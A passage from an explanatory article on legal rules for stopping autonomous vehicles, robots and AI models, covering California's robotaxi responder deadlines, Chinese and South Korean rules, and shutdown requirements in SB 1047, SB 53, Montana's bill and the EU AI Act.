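California sets time limits for driverless car companies to respond to emergency officials. After robotaxis obstructed firefighters in San Francisco, the state passed a law in 2024 on how emergency responders deal with driverless cars, and the DMV added detailed rules in April 2026. A company must answer a responder's call within 30 seconds. Officials can also send the company an electronic message marking out an emergency area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

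The company also has to give responders a plan explaining how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to switch the automation off and how to move the car. When an empty robotaxi has stopped across a fire station's exit, firefighters need these instructions more than a stop button.

Neither time limit would have helped the woman under the Cruise car in 2023, because the dragging was over before anyone could have finished a phone call. The limits are for blocked streets, and even there they may not keep the area clear. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could still drive into the area before it receives the instruction. Within that time, the company also only has to direct its cars to leave, and clearing the street will take longer if they are stuck behind one another, as some were in the power cut.

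The message to avoid an area can affect hundreds of cars, but it is much safer than a command to stop all of them. A forged stop command could leave robotaxis standing at every junction, whereas a forged message to avoid an area might leave a district without them for an hour.

### China and South Korea

In 2021, a Chinese government expert committee published ethical norms that give people the right to leave an interaction with AI, or suspend an AI system's operation, at any time. The norms are broader than Article 14, which gives these powers to people assigned to oversee the system. But they are not binding, and they do not cover how a bystander would suspend someone else's robot.

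China's rules for humanoids are also mostly voluntary. In guidelines published in July 2024, industry groups in Shanghai asked makers to set up risk warnings and emergency responses. In February 2026 a standards committee under the industry ministry published a framework that organises existing and planned humanoid standards, with a part on safety and ethics. The framework does not itself require a restaurant to give its staff a stop button for a dancing robot.

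South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes some medical and transport systems. It does not mention a stop button. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea has had more specific rules for delivery robots since November 2023. Safety-certified robots weighing up to 500 kilograms can use pavements at up to 15 kilometres an hour, with lower speed limits for heavier robots within that weight range. The certification tests include keeping to a permitted area and using pedestrian crossings. The speed limits protect pedestrians even if nobody intervenes, but a robot falling over is a separate danger, and the scheme was designed for wheeled robots.

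### Time limits and inspectors

The table compares the main binding rules, including the Pentagon's directive, which binds only the department.

| Rule | Who must be able to step in | Time limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | None | Often the provider, but an outside body for products such as surgical robots |
| Machinery Regulation | Anyone who can reach the emergency stop, and the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine | "As quickly as possible" | The manufacturer, or an outside body if a safety function relies on machine learning |
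| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators of a weapon | None | Senior officials in the department |
| California's responder rules | Emergency responders | 30 seconds to answer a call, 2 minutes to redirect cars | The DMV |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People who supervise high-impact AI | None | The science ministry |

California could set numbers because its rules cover one kind of machine. A general law cannot easily do the same, since half a second may be too slow for a saw and too abrupt for a crane. Such a law could still require each manufacturer to state how long its machine takes to stop and to test whether ordinary staff can trigger the stop in time. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which might imply such a test, but does not explicitly require one.

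### Shutting down AI without a body

Switching off an AI model that runs only on servers doesn't risk a machine falling on someone, but it may disrupt other services that depend on the model. The best-known attempt to require an off-switch for such models was SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as some modified versions of them.

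Before training such a model, the developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the training and operation of the model and of all modified versions under the developer's control. The bill did not define "promptly". Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

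The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not mention robots, but shutting down a model that directed 10,000 humanoids would raise the same problem. The robots would all lose their planning software at once, so each would need a safe state it could reach without the server.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the bill's supporters. They worried that future models could contribute to disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer that discovered its model was causing such harm would need a shutdown procedure ready, because working out which servers were running which copies might take too long during the emergency.

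Open models were the hardest case because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Developers of these models objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and early drafts of the bill left it unclear whether they would have to. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

The amendment did not satisfy the critics. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might be deleted. The amendment had largely dealt with that fear for downloaded copies, but it also meant that a dangerous open model could keep running after a "full" shutdown everywhere except on its developer's own machines.

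Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Reporting could help the authorities respond, but it does not ensure that anyone can stop the model.

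Montana's Right to Compute bill originally included a narrower duty for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Operators would have had to be able to disable the AI and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. This was better designed than a bare off-switch requirement, because a power station has to keep running after the AI stops. The version that became law in 2025 requires only a risk management policy.

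Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, instead of requiring a technical off-switch. Such an order takes far longer than pressing a button, and it cannot recover copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.
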